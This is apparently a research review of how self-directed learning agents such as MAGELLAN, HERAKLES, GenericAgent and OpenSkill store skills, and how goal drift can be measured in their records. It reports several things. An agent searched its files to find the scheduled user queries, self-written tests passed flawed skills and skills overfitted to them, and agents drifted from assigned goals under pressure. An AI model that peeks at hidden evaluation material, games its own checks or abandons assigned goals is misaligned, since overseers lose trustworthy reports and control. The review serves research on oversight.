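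Cloos and colleagues point out that in most agents of this kind, an engineered signal such as learning progress still defines what counts as development. MAGELLAN's records are therefore weak evidence about what a language model would choose for itself. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares the goals that models and people select in a simple, controlled task. According to the paper, researchers had used language models to choose interesting problems, assuming that the models had absorbed human ideas of what is interesting, but had not compared the models' choices with people's. The difference reported in its title is a reason not to assume that an agent would choose the same goals if a language model replaced MAGELLAN's formula.

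### Replacing every goal

Gaven and colleagues also studied what happens when the goals change. They paused a single training run every 50,000 episodes, replaced all the goals with unseen ones, and resumed training.

This produced ten separate branches rather than one agent that went through ten replacements in sequence, so the experiment can't show whether repeated changes would gradually damage an agent's skills or predictions. The branches are also not independent tests, because they all started from the same run, and an oddity in that run's early training could affect all of them.

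How hard it is to adapt to new goals depends on when they replace the old ones. If the agent is in the middle of learning to grow plants, a predictor that generalises well should assign high learning progress to the new plant goals straight away, so the agent can carry on with almost no interruption. With a per-goal tracker, the agent would have to rediscover which new goals are worth practising, and 80% of them might be impossible.

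If the agent has stopped making progress, generalisation is less helpful. The predictor may correctly recognise new goals that the agent has already mastered, but it has no signal for the next category because the agent has not yet started to succeed there. The agent will have to find its first successes through random choices. A fast recovery is therefore evidence of good generalisation in the first situation, but could depend heavily on luck in the second.

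Gaven and colleagues conclude that MAGELLAN's generalisation lets the agent adapt to changing goal spaces. This seems right for new goals that resemble the old ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether it holds for unfamiliar kinds of activity, such as building fences for the animals.

The experimenters chose the new goals and when to introduce them, so the experiment also doesn't test drift that the agent causes itself. The old goals were gone, so the agent had to practise the new ones. The goals it selected would have changed suddenly even if its competence and selection rule had stayed the same.

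However, the branches could help researchers separate the two kinds of change. The original run continued with its old goals, so it can serve as a control. If practice moved from plants to herbivores only in a branch, replacing the goals probably caused the shift, but probably not if practice moved at the same rate in the original run. Researchers would need to sort both lists of goals into the same categories and allow for different numbers of goals in each.

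The replacement also shows how people can steer an agent like this. A user who wanted more plant goals and fewer animal goals would have to edit MAGELLAN's list of goals or change its sampling formula, because it has no instruction to rewrite. Removing every animal goal would stop the agent from choosing them, but it might also remove skills that other goals depend on, as when Forestier and colleagues made their robot practise only with the ball.

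### What the buffers keep

Both of MAGELLAN's stores keep only their most recent entries. The 5,000 saved outcomes cover 1% of a 500,000-episode run, so by the end the agent's first successes and nearly all of its failures at goals it later mastered are gone from the buffer.

These limits make sense for the predictor. If it learned from outcomes from early in the run, it would underestimate the agent's present ability.

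To study drift over a whole run, researchers would need a log of every episode's goal and outcome. At 100 bytes per entry, all 500,000 episodes would take up only about 50 megabytes. The log would show the complete mix of selected goals and the observed success rate for each category. If it also included starting situations, researchers could retrain a predictor on it in the original order and roughly reconstruct the missing predictions.

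### HERAKLES: turning mastered goals into skills

MAGELLAN selects goals to practise but doesn't store skills for reuse. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a second system that stores them, and tests the combination in Crafter, where goals such as making a pickaxe depend on earlier ones such as collecting wood. The goals are again supplied, and the revised version of the experiment uses 17 of them, with five runs of 250,000 steps.

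HERAKLES has two policies. The high-level policy, the language model Mistral 7B, picks a skill based on a description of the scene. The low-level policy, a much smaller network with about two million weights, takes images of the game as input and carries out the skill through elementary actions such as moving left.

In an invented episode, MAGELLAN selects the goal "collect wood". At first the high-level policy has to guide the work closely:

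1. It calls the skill "go to tree", and the low-level policy walks to a tree in 12 moves.
2. It calls the elementary action "chop tree", and the agent gets some wood.
3. The program joins the 13 actions into one sequence and labels it "collect wood".
4. The low-level policy trains on this sequence, as well as on the 12 moves labelled "go to tree".

After enough practice, the low-level policy can collect wood without help. The high-level policy can then call "collect wood" as a single step toward a harder goal, such as placing a table. Carta and colleagues call this process skill compilation.

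A language model that controlled every elementary action made little progress on the harder goals. In an earlier version of the experiment, with ten goals and four runs, it almost never learned to make a wooden pickaxe, while HERAKLES reached a success rate of 93%. The gap is partly due to Carta and colleagues measuring training in decisions by the high-level policy. One decision in HERAKLES can start a skill lasting up to 128 actions in the game, whereas the comparison agent gets one action per decision, so HERAKLES could have had far more experience of the game. The result is good evidence that skills reduce the number of decisions the language model needs to make, but weaker evidence that they reduce the total number of actions needed for learning.

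### A skill list that changes at every step

HERAKLES uses a second predictor to decide which skills the high-level policy may call. MAGELLAN predicts whether the whole agent will reach a goal, while this predictor estimates whether the low-level policy can do so alone from its present situation. At each step, skill *g* joins the list of options with probability

*p_g* = max(*C*(*s*, *g*), ε),

where *C* is the predicted chance of success and ε is a small minimum that keeps every skill available occasionally. Elementary actions are always on the list.

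Unlike a fixed skill library, the list therefore changes with the agent's surroundings. If the predicted success rate for "collect wood" is 0.9 beside a forest and 0.1 in a desert, the skill appears in about 90% of lists beside the forest and 10% in the desert. Counting the skills on one list wouldn't show how many the agent has learned.

A skill can also appear on the list without being learned. Carta and colleagues found that an agent acting at random reaches a tree within 128 steps about 90% of the time, so "Go to tree" could get a high predicted success rate while the low-level policy was still acting at random. Unlike OMNI, the formula for HERAKLES's list doesn't correct for chance successes.

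The opposite error, wrongly giving a useful skill almost no chance of success, might correct itself slowly because the high-level policy can rarely call the skill, so the program collects few attempts that would prove the prediction wrong. If a log showed that the skill was rarely used, a reader couldn't tell from that alone whether the agent was bad at it, the predictor was wrong, or the language model tended to choose something else.

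To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which skills were available as well as which one was chosen. HERAKLES's high-level buffer is an unusually good record of both, since each entry contains the goal, the scene description, the available skills, the chosen skill and the reward. But the high-level policy trains on fresh batches of 2,496 decisions, so researchers would probably have to copy each batch before the program discarded it.

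### How skill calls change during training

Carta and colleagues plotted how often the high-level policy called each skill while pursuing three fixed goals: collecting wood, placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe. In the first 10,000 high-level steps, it mostly chose elementary moves and "go to tree", which it called about ten times per attempt. Between 10,000 and 20,000 steps, it used fewer elementary actions and more compiled skills. By 25,000 steps, "collect wood" had largely replaced "go to tree" in attempts at the two harder goals.

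These plots show a large change in subgoals while the main goal stayed the same. They also show that frequent use of a subgoal does not necessarily indicate a preference for it. The agent called "go to tree" ten times per attempt because the low-level policy was bad at it and needed repeated calls. When the agent improved, the count fell. The agent still went to trees, but these trips were now part of "collect wood" and were logged under that name.

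Researchers studying drift would have to choose which level to measure. The selected goals could stay constant while the skill calls changed completely, or the other way round. Elementary actions are a third level, and their counts could stay the same when the skill calls change, since a compiled skill may use the same moves as the separate calls it replaced.

In an ablation (a test that disables part of a system) that helps identify the cause, Carta and colleagues froze the language model so that only the other parts of the system could learn. For the first 10,000 high-level steps, this version did about as well as the full one on a score that combines success rates across goals. It then levelled off while the full version kept improving. The early gains evidently didn't depend on training the language model. If researchers had logged the frozen model's skill calls, any change in them would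 have to come from the scene, the goal or the list of available skills, because the model itself couldn't change.

### What can be read from skills stored in weights

Voyager's skills are programs that people can read, but a skill in HERAKLES is spread across the low-level network's weights. Researchers have to run the network and watch it to see whether "collect wood" avoids lava.

The main records and their uses are as follows:

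| Record | What researchers could learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level weights at one moment | Success at any goal, by testing | When and how the agent learned it |
| Log of skill calls | Which skills the agent used for each goal | Which other skills were available |
| High-level buffer | The options, the choice and the reward | Older batches |
| Low-level buffers | Each action, with the goal or skill it served | Older actions |

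The low-level buffers improve on the memory of Forestier and colleagues' robot in one respect, because they store every action with the goal the agent was pursuing. HERAKLES stores each action twice, once under the skill and once under the main goal. But an attempt can include up to 64 high-level steps of up to 128 actions each, or 8,192 actions, so a buffer of 100,000 actions might hold only 12 attempts of the maximum length. Most attempts would be much shorter.

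Testing the weights is practical when the list of goals is short. Carta and colleagues measured success rates in 40 unfamiliar environments at regular intervals, which for 17 goals would mean 680 attempts for each saved version of the agent. With versions saved throughout the run, researchers could go back and measure competence at any stage, even on goals that nobody had thought to test at the time. They couldn't do this just by reading a program library, although they could run old programs too.

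Tests with new goals can also reveal abilities that don't appear in the training records. Carta and colleagues asked HERAKLES to make a wooden sword, which had not been a training goal, and it succeeded 69% of the time. It also collected four pieces of wood in every test, although it had trained only on "collect wood". These tests involve the whole agent, so they don't show how much of the ability is in the low-level weights and how much comes from the language model's planning.

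The paper reports 0.69 ± 0.46 for the sword and describes the 0.46 as the variation over four runs. However, 0.46 is also the standard deviation of individual attempts if 69% succeed and each counts as 1 or 0. Readers therefore can't tell whether all four runs were fairly good at making swords or three were excellent and one failed.

The biggest problem for a historical record is that stored skills can change. A program file stays the same until someone edits it, but training a shared network on a new skill can damage an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An early description of HERAKLES gave each skill its own small network, so new skills could not overwrite old ones. The revised version uses one network for all the skills, with a method for reducing forgetting. Separate networks would be easier to study because researchers could date, copy or delete each skill on its own.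 A shared network can transfer learning between skills, but researchers have to retest all of them after each update.

This also affects human control. If people removed "collect coal" from the list of options to stop the agent from collecting coal, the high-level policy could no longer call the skill. But the low-level weights would retain the ability, and the language model could still guide the agent to coal with elementary actions. People would have to check what the agent collected, because the skill's absence from the log wouldn't show that the restriction had worked.

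## Skill records of agents that keep learning across tasks (2025 to 2026)

HERAKLES stores its skills in a network's weights, so researchers have to run the network to find out what it can do. Other recent agents store skills as text or code, as Voyager did, but save more about each one, such as how often the agent has used it, which failures led to it and which tests it passed. Most of these agents get their tasks from people, though GenericAgent also chooses its own when its user leaves it idle.

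### How GenericAgent scores a task

GenericAgent works on a user's computer through the browser, files and terminal. By default, a script prompts it every six minutes to consult its exploration procedure. If it has no tasks waiting, it plans a new list.

It plans from a skill tree, a two-level map in which categories such as web automation contain named skills. Each skill has its scripts and a usage counter that only goes up. The agent scores every candidate task with a weighted sum. With the starting weights, the total is

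0.3*B* + 0.2*D* + 0.3*U* + 0.2*I*,

where *B* is breadth, *D* is depth, *U* is utility and *I* is innovation. The language model estimates utility and innovation on a scale from 1 to 10, while breadth and depth come from the skill tree:

*B* = 10 × max(0, 1 − *n*/(*n̄* + 1)) and *D* = 10 × *u*/(*u*_max + 1).

Here *n* is the number of skills in the task's category, *n̄* is the average number per category, *u* is the target skill's usage count, and *u*_max is the highest count in the tree.

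Take an invented agent with 30 skills in five categories, an average of six. It has one charting skill, used four times, and 12 web skills, including its most-used skill, logging in to websites, with 39 uses. It is considering whether to extend its charting skill to maps or make its logins more reliable. The breadth score for maps is 10 × (1 − 1/7), or 8.6, and the depth score is 10 × 4/40, or 1.0. With invented estimates for the other two scores, the totals are:

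| | Weight | Draw maps | Improve logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Depth | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| Utility | 0.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Innovation | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 6.2 | 4.8 |

The agent would rank drawing maps above logins. If its user changed the weight for breadth to 0.1 and the weight for depth to 0.4, maps would score 4.7 and logins 6.7, reversing the order. People can therefore steer this agent by editing four weights, and anyone who has the component scores can calculate the new ranking without running the agent again. They can't calculate how the candidates themselves would change, because the language model generates those.

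The breadth score is designed to change the agent's goals as it adds skills. If the agent adds a second charting skill, the breadth score for charts falls from 8.6 to 7.2, and it keeps falling as the category fills up. Depth instead favors further work on skills that the agent uses more often. The agent also adds to its usage counters at the end of each exploration task, so some of the recorded use may come from exploration, and a single counter can't separate that from use requested by the user.

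### The four-category rule and the changing weights

Each list of planned tasks must cover at least four categories of skill. This rule is stricter for shorter lists, allowing at most two tasks per category in a list of five but up to seven in a list of ten. Because the rule requires variety, a varied list is weak evidence that the language model would choose varied tasks without it. A user who wanted only charting tasks would have to change the rule as well as the weights.

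GenericAgent also adjusts the four weights it uses to score tasks. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the agent cuts the weight of that task's dominant component by 10%. If a task scored below 5 but the agent used the skill more than five times, it raises that weight by 10%. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose the invented agent improves its logins anyway and uses the skill six times that month. If "dominant" means the highest component score, the weight for depth rises from 0.20 to 0.22, or 0.216 after rescaling. Logins would overtake maps only after seven such increases, so the mix of goals would shift slowly.

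A completely new skill presumably has no uses, so its depth score is zero. Even with perfect scores for everything else, its total under the starting weights is exactly 8, and the downward correction requires more than 8. At first, then, the agent can't correct for new skills that it overrated, although these seem the most likely to go unused.

A dated log of the weights would help researchers explain drift in this agent. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the agent moved from charts to logins because the weights changed, the charts category filled up, or the language model revised its estimates of utility.

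The experiments on GenericAgent test how well it completes tasks that people assign. None of them varies the weights or the four-category rule, and its developers acknowledge that they don't have enough long-term data to show that the weight adjustment works. In one experiment, the agent did nine similar research tasks on GitHub and turned its experience into written instructions, then into a program. Its token use fell from 222,203 in the first round to 23,010 in the last. This is good evidence that saved skills reduce the tokens needed for repeated work, but the experiment didn't test what the agent would choose to explore.

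### What a small agent chose for itself

Nachkov and colleagues observed an agent's own choices. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tools to read, write and list files. In each run, the agent reads any message from the user and writes itself a task. It then repeatedly plans, runs code and reads the output, and finally writes to its long-term memory file. The rest of its memory resets before the next run.

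Besides the calculators, password generators and prime-number checkers, it wrote a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Several of the number checkers are similar, which suggests that its tasks were less varied than their names imply.

People could direct the agent in three ways:

- **The system prompt.** The agent explored the files around it only when the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck reading the same files again and again. The instruction worked but had a side effect that nobody wanted.
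- **Feedback between runs.** Users gave this only occasionally, and its effect soon wore off because the agent didn't save it.
- **An assigned task.** The agent was allowed to refine, change or replace any task that a user gave it. It followed detailed, step-by-step instructions very reliably but often failed when a request was vague.

Nachkov and colleagues describe all of these results only qualitatively. They don't report how many runs they did, how many tasks the agent proposed, how often users gave feedback or how often the agent replaced an assigned task. Their statement that the agent adjusted its tasks "reasonably" after feedback is their own judgment. The experiment shows that feedback can change this agent's goals, but not how far or how predictably.

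The agent selects what to write in its memory file, so the file may omit some of the proposed tasks. A complete record would require a separate program to log every proposed task along with the user's latest message.

Such an experiment would also have to hide upcoming messages from the agent. When asked to predict the user's next query, the agent searched the files, found the list of scheduled queries in the main program and answered correctly. An agent with this access could respond to an instruction before the experiment introduced it.

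### Guardrails from failures

Voyager kept programs that worked and lost most of the ones that failed. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Steve-Evolving*, present a Minecraft agent that learns from both. People assign its tasks, and a language model divides each task into subgoals, such as mining logs. For every attempt at a subgoal, the agent saves:

- the subgoal and the state of the game before and after;
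- whether the attempt succeeded;
- what changed, such as the items in the inventory;
- one of 11 failure reasons, such as getting stuck or lacking a tool;
- measurements, such as how much the agent's position varied.

The agent adds these entries to an append-only store, so a later success doesn't erase an earlier failure. An index records the time and place of each attempt. Researchers could use the store to calculate success rates for each kind of subgoal over time, which Voyager's task lists don't allow.

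Suppose the agent tries three times to mine logs near a pool of lava, gets stuck each time and collects nothing. The language model reads the entries for these attempts and writes a guardrail with a symptom, a root cause, a rule and a way to recover. Here the rule might be to move to safe ground before mining. After a success, the model writes a skill with a goal, preconditions, steps, checks and known ways to fail. Later planning prompts can include both guardrails and skills.

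Xie and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured success rates on four groups of harder tasks:

| Version | Iron | Redstone | Diamond | Armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 27.4% |
| Without skills | 52.4% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 24.1% |
| Without guardrails | 45.4% | 21.7% | 10.1% | 18.3% |
| Planner sees neither | 21.9% | 12.6% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

In every group, removing the guardrails hurt performance more than removing the skills did. A library that stored only successes would therefore have left out the more useful part of what this agent learned. Removing both hurt performance far more than the two separate losses combined, perhaps because skills and guardrails partly make up for each other.

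Guardrails can also change an agent's subgoals by discouraging the planner from trying certain things again. This could make a mistaken guardrail hard to correct. An agent that wrongly concludes it can't cross rivers may stop trying and never collect evidence that it can. Something similar may have happened to Agent 12 after it wrote that climbing was a dead end.

A later version of the system, renamed MineEvolve, makes such mistakes easier to trace. Each entry lists the attempts that support it. A language model checks new entries before they enter the library and gives a reason for each rejection. If researchers also saved the rejected entries, they could compare what the agent proposed with what it kept.

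The library grew from 75 entries after 50 episodes to 334 after 400, but the average text passed from it to the planner only about doubled, from 628 to 1,216 tokens. Most entries probably had no effect on any given plan. To explain why a subgoal changed, researchers would need a log of the entries that the planner received.

Testing can also change a library if the agent keeps learning while researchers measure its performance. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) describes another Minecraft system, which freezes its library before the final tests. The agent can look up its plans, actions and "traps" during a test but can't change them, so the library reflects only what the agent learned in training.

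### Skills that pass their own tests

Minecraft gives an agent clear evidence of success, such as a new item in its inventory. Many tasks on a computer don't. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkill*, built a system that writes its own tests as well as its own skills. It starts with a task from a person and works as follows:

1. It searches documentation, code repositories and the web, and plans between one and four skills.
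2. A separate model session writes tests based on facts that it can check, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset.
3. The agent writes the skills, and the program runs the tests.
4. If a test fails, the system diagnoses the cause and revises the skills. It searches again if the problem is missing knowledge and not a bug.
5. It stops when every test passes or after three rounds of revision.

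On a benchmark covering 11 fields, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 43.6% of the hidden tests with these skills and 25.5% without any skills.

The system's own verdicts were much less reliable. Yan and colleagues compared 84 of them with the results of the hidden tests. Converted from percentages into counts, the results were:

| | Earned credit on the hidden tests | Earned none |
|---|---|---|
| Passed its own tests | 33 | 25 |
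| Failed its own tests | 8 | 18 |

Of the successes the system would have recorded, 43% were false. The system's tests agreed with the hidden tests in 61% of cases, while a detector that always answered "failed" would have agreed in 51%. In a sample of 15 tasks, a language model judged that the system's tests covered 89% of what the hidden tests were meant to check, so a test can apparently cover the right subject and still give the wrong answer.

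More revision didn't always help. On a social reasoning benchmark, the average score fell from 82.7% with a limit of three rounds to 79.9% with five and 78.0% with ten. Yan and colleagues suspect that the skills became too closely fitted to the system's own tests.

OpenSkill edits each skill in place and keeps the last version rather than the best one, so the final folder doesn't show whether an earlier version was better. Saving a copy from each round would let researchers run the old versions and find out when a skill improved or got worse.

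### What usage counts add

A list of successes doesn't distinguish a skill that an agent uses every day from one that it never uses again, but usage counts can. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared two models that built up skills over a series of tasks. GPT-4o accumulated a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. The size of a library is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent relies on it.

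But usage counts also depend heavily on the model that selects the lessons. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly try to improve a machine-learning program and save short lessons from each attempt. The model gpt-oss-120b selected between 6.4 and 7.1 lessons per attempt, whereas gpt-6-sol selected 0.5 or 0.6. Switching from the first model to the second halfway through a run would reduce usage by more than 90%, even if the agent's goals stayed the same.

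One of their designs records how often each lesson was in use during an attempt that set a new best score. This is more informative than a simple count, but it doesn't show that the lesson caused the improvement, because when a model selects seven lessons at a time, all seven get credit for each new best score.

Like GenericAgent's counters, such totals don't record timing, so an agent that did all its charting in January and all its email in June could have equal counts for both. Monthly copies of the counters would reveal the change.

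### Deleting, merging and rewriting skills

Agents with large libraries have trouble finding the right skill, so many systems tidy them up. Tam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this across three models and two benchmarks:

| Method | What happens | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A lesson disappears after five attempts in a row without use | 4.1% |
| Promotion | A useful lesson becomes a standing rule in every prompt | 3.0% |
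| Merging | A new lesson joins an old one if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 2.2% |

Voyager's library is cumulative, so old skills remain even if the agent never returns to them. A library that deletes unused lessons instead reflects recent activity, and researchers could compare copies from different dates to see how that activity changed. But what remains also depends on how often the model selects lessons. gpt-6-sol selects 0.6 lessons per attempt, or three in five attempts, so on average no more than about three older lessons can remain.

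Deleted lessons are useful evidence because they show what an agent learned and then stopped using. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that gives each skill a confidence score and moves skills that fall to zero or below into a "graveyard", where the agent can no longer retrieve them. In one run, three skills ended up there. If the graveyard keeps their text, researchers can still read them, and the agent benefits as much as if they had been deleted.

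After promotion to a standing rule, a lesson appears in every prompt, so the agent no longer selects it. A researcher who looked only at selections might conclude that the agent had abandoned the lesson, even though it now influenced every attempt.

Merging is worse for the history, as an invented example shows:

| Skill | Uses in the first half | Uses in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Copy data from a website | 30 | 10 |
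| Fill in a form on a website | 10 | 30 |
| Merged skill: use a website | 40 | 40 |

The agent moved from collecting information to submitting it, which a user might well want to know, but its activity appears perfectly steady after the merger. Reversing the calculation requires the original counts.

Rewriting a skill under the same name causes a different error. If the first version of "use a website" only copied data and a later version also submits forms, the old uses will seem to include submitting forms. Renaming a skill can create false drift, because one skill seems to disappear and another seems to replace it. Each usage record therefore needs to identify the version the agent used.

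*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, lists lineage and verification evidence among the parts of an editable skill record. The lineage of a merged skill would have to include both original skills. To study drift, researchers would also need the old text, the old counts and the date. In GenericAgent, people still merge categories and retire old tools by hand, so they could copy the skill tree first.

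Keeping a separate record of each attempt preserves more evidence for researchers and may also help the agent. Tam and colleagues tested two ways of fitting a long history of attempts into a limited prompt. One kept a short digest of every attempt and let the agent reopen the full version, while the other combined older attempts into a running summary. On the tasks tested, the digests improved results by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.3% for the summary.

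### Revision histories on GitHub

Public code repositories already keep much of this history. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, normally stores the date, author and previous text of each saved change, or commit, so people can usually recover a skill after someone rewrites or deletes it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) collected 84,200 agent skills from GitHub and 750,898 related commits, about nine per skill.

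*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills for coding agents, a far larger record of revisions than any single experiment provides. The commits show how the skills changed, but not which tasks an agent considered, which attempts failed or how often it used a skill. People also wrote many of the changes. Over a third of the commits that revised the skills carried the signature of an AI agent or other bot, though the true share could be higher because a person can commit an agent's work under their own name.

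Commits that revised a skill were also more likely than other commits to change the agent's configuration, including the files that hold its standing instructions. This makes drift harder to study, because only a change in behavior under constant instructions counts as drift. If an agent starts to write more tests after such a commit, the cause could be the revised skill or a new instruction. Researchers can check the GitHub history, which contains both files, to see whether the instructions changed.

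## Applying direct tests of goal drift to the saved records (2025 to 2026)

A GitHub history can show that an agent's instructions stayed the same, but researchers still need a way to measure whether its goals changed. Two studies have measured goal drift directly, but both used agents with an assigned goal, so only parts of their methods work on an exploring agent's records.

### Drift from an assigned goal

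Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of the simulated stock portfolio. One group of stocks suited the assigned goal and the other suited a competing goal. The emails and news articles continued to pressure the agent for 30 simulated quarters, but none contained an order to change.

The drift score compares the share of the budget an agent spends on suitable stocks with the share it spends in a baseline run without pressure, averaged over 20 pairs of runs. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding two sentences that told the agent to pursue only its own goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every model.

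In a harder test, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then notice this and switch to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of maximising profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

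To find out what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so the length of the history was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of these examples. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

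*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the experiment with newer models, usually ten runs each. Its score uses the agent's position at one moment:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) / total.

An agent with all its money in suitable stocks scores 0, and one with all its money in unsuitable stocks scores 1. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near 0 for 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then gave the newer models the portfolio and conversation of a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

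Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue. The amount of drift an agent inherits therefore depends on the setting as well as the model.

Some of the measured drift may also have come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini struggled to follow its goal perfectly when the prompt didn't explicitly tell agents to reinvest money already tied up in stocks, but it consistently succeeded when the prompt included one extra sentence saying so.

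### What carries over to an exploring agent

Neither drift score works for an exploring agent, which is supposed to change its goals and has no group of "suitable" tasks to count. But researchers can reuse much of the experimental design:

| In the stock experiments | For an exploring agent |
|---|---|
| Count purchases instead of relying on what the agent says about its goal | Count the tasks it proposes |
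| Compare runs with and without pressure, using the same random seed | Compare copies of a run that differ in one respect |
| Score purchases and old holdings separately | Measure new proposals separately from the stored archive |
| Replace the agent's history with filler or another model's work | Give the goal generator a different task history |
| Rewrite the system prompt and keep the history | Change the instruction and keep the saved state and task history |

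A running total doesn't show when an agent drifted. A stock-trading agent with the same budget every quarter might buy the wrong stocks for the first five quarters and the right ones for the next 25. Arike and colleagues' score, which is a running total, would be about 0.17 at the end, assuming a perfect baseline. An agent that bought the right stocks for 25 quarters and then the wrong ones for five would get the same score. A snapshot at the end would distinguish the two, provided the first agent had also sold its old stocks. An exploring agent's archive has the same problem as the running total, so researchers should compare the tasks from separate periods.

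### A drift calculation on 24 tasks

Suppose an invented agent proposes 24 tasks while its instructions stay the same. Researchers divide them into an early half and a late half:

| | Gathering | Crafting | Fighting | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tasks | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) | 2 (17%) | 1 (8%) | 12 |
| Late tasks | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 3 (25%) | 12 |
| Difference in share | −25 points | 0 | +8 points | +17 points | |

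A simple measure of the change is the total variation distance. If *pᵢ* is the early share of category *i* and *qᵢ* is its late share, then

TV = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|.

Here the distance is half of (0.25 + 0 + 0.083 + 0.167), which is 0.25. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. A distance of 0.25 means that a quarter of the early tasks, three out of 12, would have to change category to produce the late mix.

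The distance doesn't show which categories grew, so researchers should publish the counts with it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly criticizes overall drift scores for agents with assigned goals. The goal may have dropped out of the agent's context, or the agent may still have it but apply it to the wrong object. These failures need different fixes, and a single score doesn't distinguish them.

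A distance of 0.25 may sound like clear evidence of drift, but two small samples from an unchanging agent will rarely match exactly. A permutation test shows how much difference to expect from chance:

1. Put all 24 tasks in one pool, which gives nine gathering, six crafting, five fighting and four building tasks.
2. Shuffle them and deal out 12 "early" and 12 "late" tasks.
3. Calculate the total variation distance between the two groups.
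4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the distance is at least 0.25.

There are about 2.7 million ways to divide these 24 tasks, few enough to work out the exact answer. In 73% of them, the distance is 0.25 or more. The average distance is 0.28, so the invented agent's early and late tasks are slightly more alike than the two groups in a typical random split.

With so few tasks, the test could detect only a very large change. The distance would have to reach 0.58 before fewer than 5% of shuffles matched it, which means seven of the 12 tasks would have to change category. The failure to find drift is therefore weak evidence that the agent was stable. If the agent had proposed 120 tasks in each half with the same percentages, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce a distance of 0.25.

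### Why one run is not enough

A longer run helps, but the permutation test still assumes that, without drift, the tasks could have come in any order. In practice, tasks come in streaks, because an agent working toward an iron pickaxe will propose several mining and crafting tasks in a row.

The test can seem to prove drift in an agent that works on one theme at a time, even if its long-term mix of tasks never changes. Suppose the agent proposes six gathering tasks, then six crafting, six fighting and six building, and repeats the cycle from task 25. If the record covers only the first 24 tasks, its early and late halves have no themes in common, so the distance is 1, and only about two shuffles in a million would match it.

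Researchers can avoid this error by treating each run as a single observation. They could calculate the change in gathering's share in each run and check whether the changes go in the same direction. If increases and decreases are equally likely, five runs will all change in the same direction 2 times out of 32, or about 6% of the time. With six runs, the figure is 3%. Colas and colleagues used five runs for each version of LMA3, so this test would just miss the usual 5% standard even if the share changed in the same direction in every run.

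Long runs can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with goals. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes this in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. Researchers who had only one of these runs could easily mistake a breakdown for a change in the agent's interests.

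### How the records can change the answer

The distance depends heavily on the categories. If researchers combined gathering with building, and crafting with fighting, the same 24 tasks would split seven to five in the early period and six to six in the late one, and the distance would fall from 0.25 to 0.08. If they treated every differently worded task as its own category, and the agent never repeated a task, the distance would be 1. Researchers should therefore choose the categories before they look at the results. The person or model labeling the tasks should also see them in random order and without dates.

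Missing proposals can also make goals appear to drift. Suppose the goal generator proposed six tasks of each type in both halves, 24 each time, and a filter passed only the 12 in the table. The generator's mix didn't change, but the filter may have started to reject gathering tasks as repeats and let through more of the others. A filter that enforces variety can also hide a real change in the proposals. Researchers can rule out both errors for Voyager, which attempts every task it proposes, but not for an archive that leaves out rejected tasks.

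The environment can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues designed Voyager to respond to its surroundings, so that an agent in a desert would learn to collect sand and cactus before iron. Imagine a generator that proposes wood-related tasks 75% of the time in a forest and 25% of the time in a desert:

| | Proposed in the forest | Proposed in the desert | Share about wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tasks | 8, of which 6 about wood | 4, of which 1 about wood | 7 of 12 |
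| Late tasks | 4, of which 3 about wood | 8, of which 2 about wood | 5 of 12 |

The overall distance is 0.17, although the generator responds to each terrain exactly as it did before. Comparing forest tasks only with forest tasks, and desert tasks only with desert tasks, gives zero.

This correction works only if the records include the terrain for each proposal, and it can hide goal drift if the agent chose to walk into the desert. The agent's growing competence can also change the mix of tasks, as it does by design in MAGELLAN. Researchers can see from a well-dated archive that the mix changed, but they will often struggle to find the cause by sorting old tasks.

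### Running the same prompt under two instructions

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by returning to a saved moment and asking the goal generator for new proposals. They give it the same inventory, surroundings and task history under two different instructions, ask for a proposal many times under each, and compare the results. The agent doesn't carry out the proposals, so one can't influence the next. Only the instruction changes, so the agent's competence and environment are the same in both groups.

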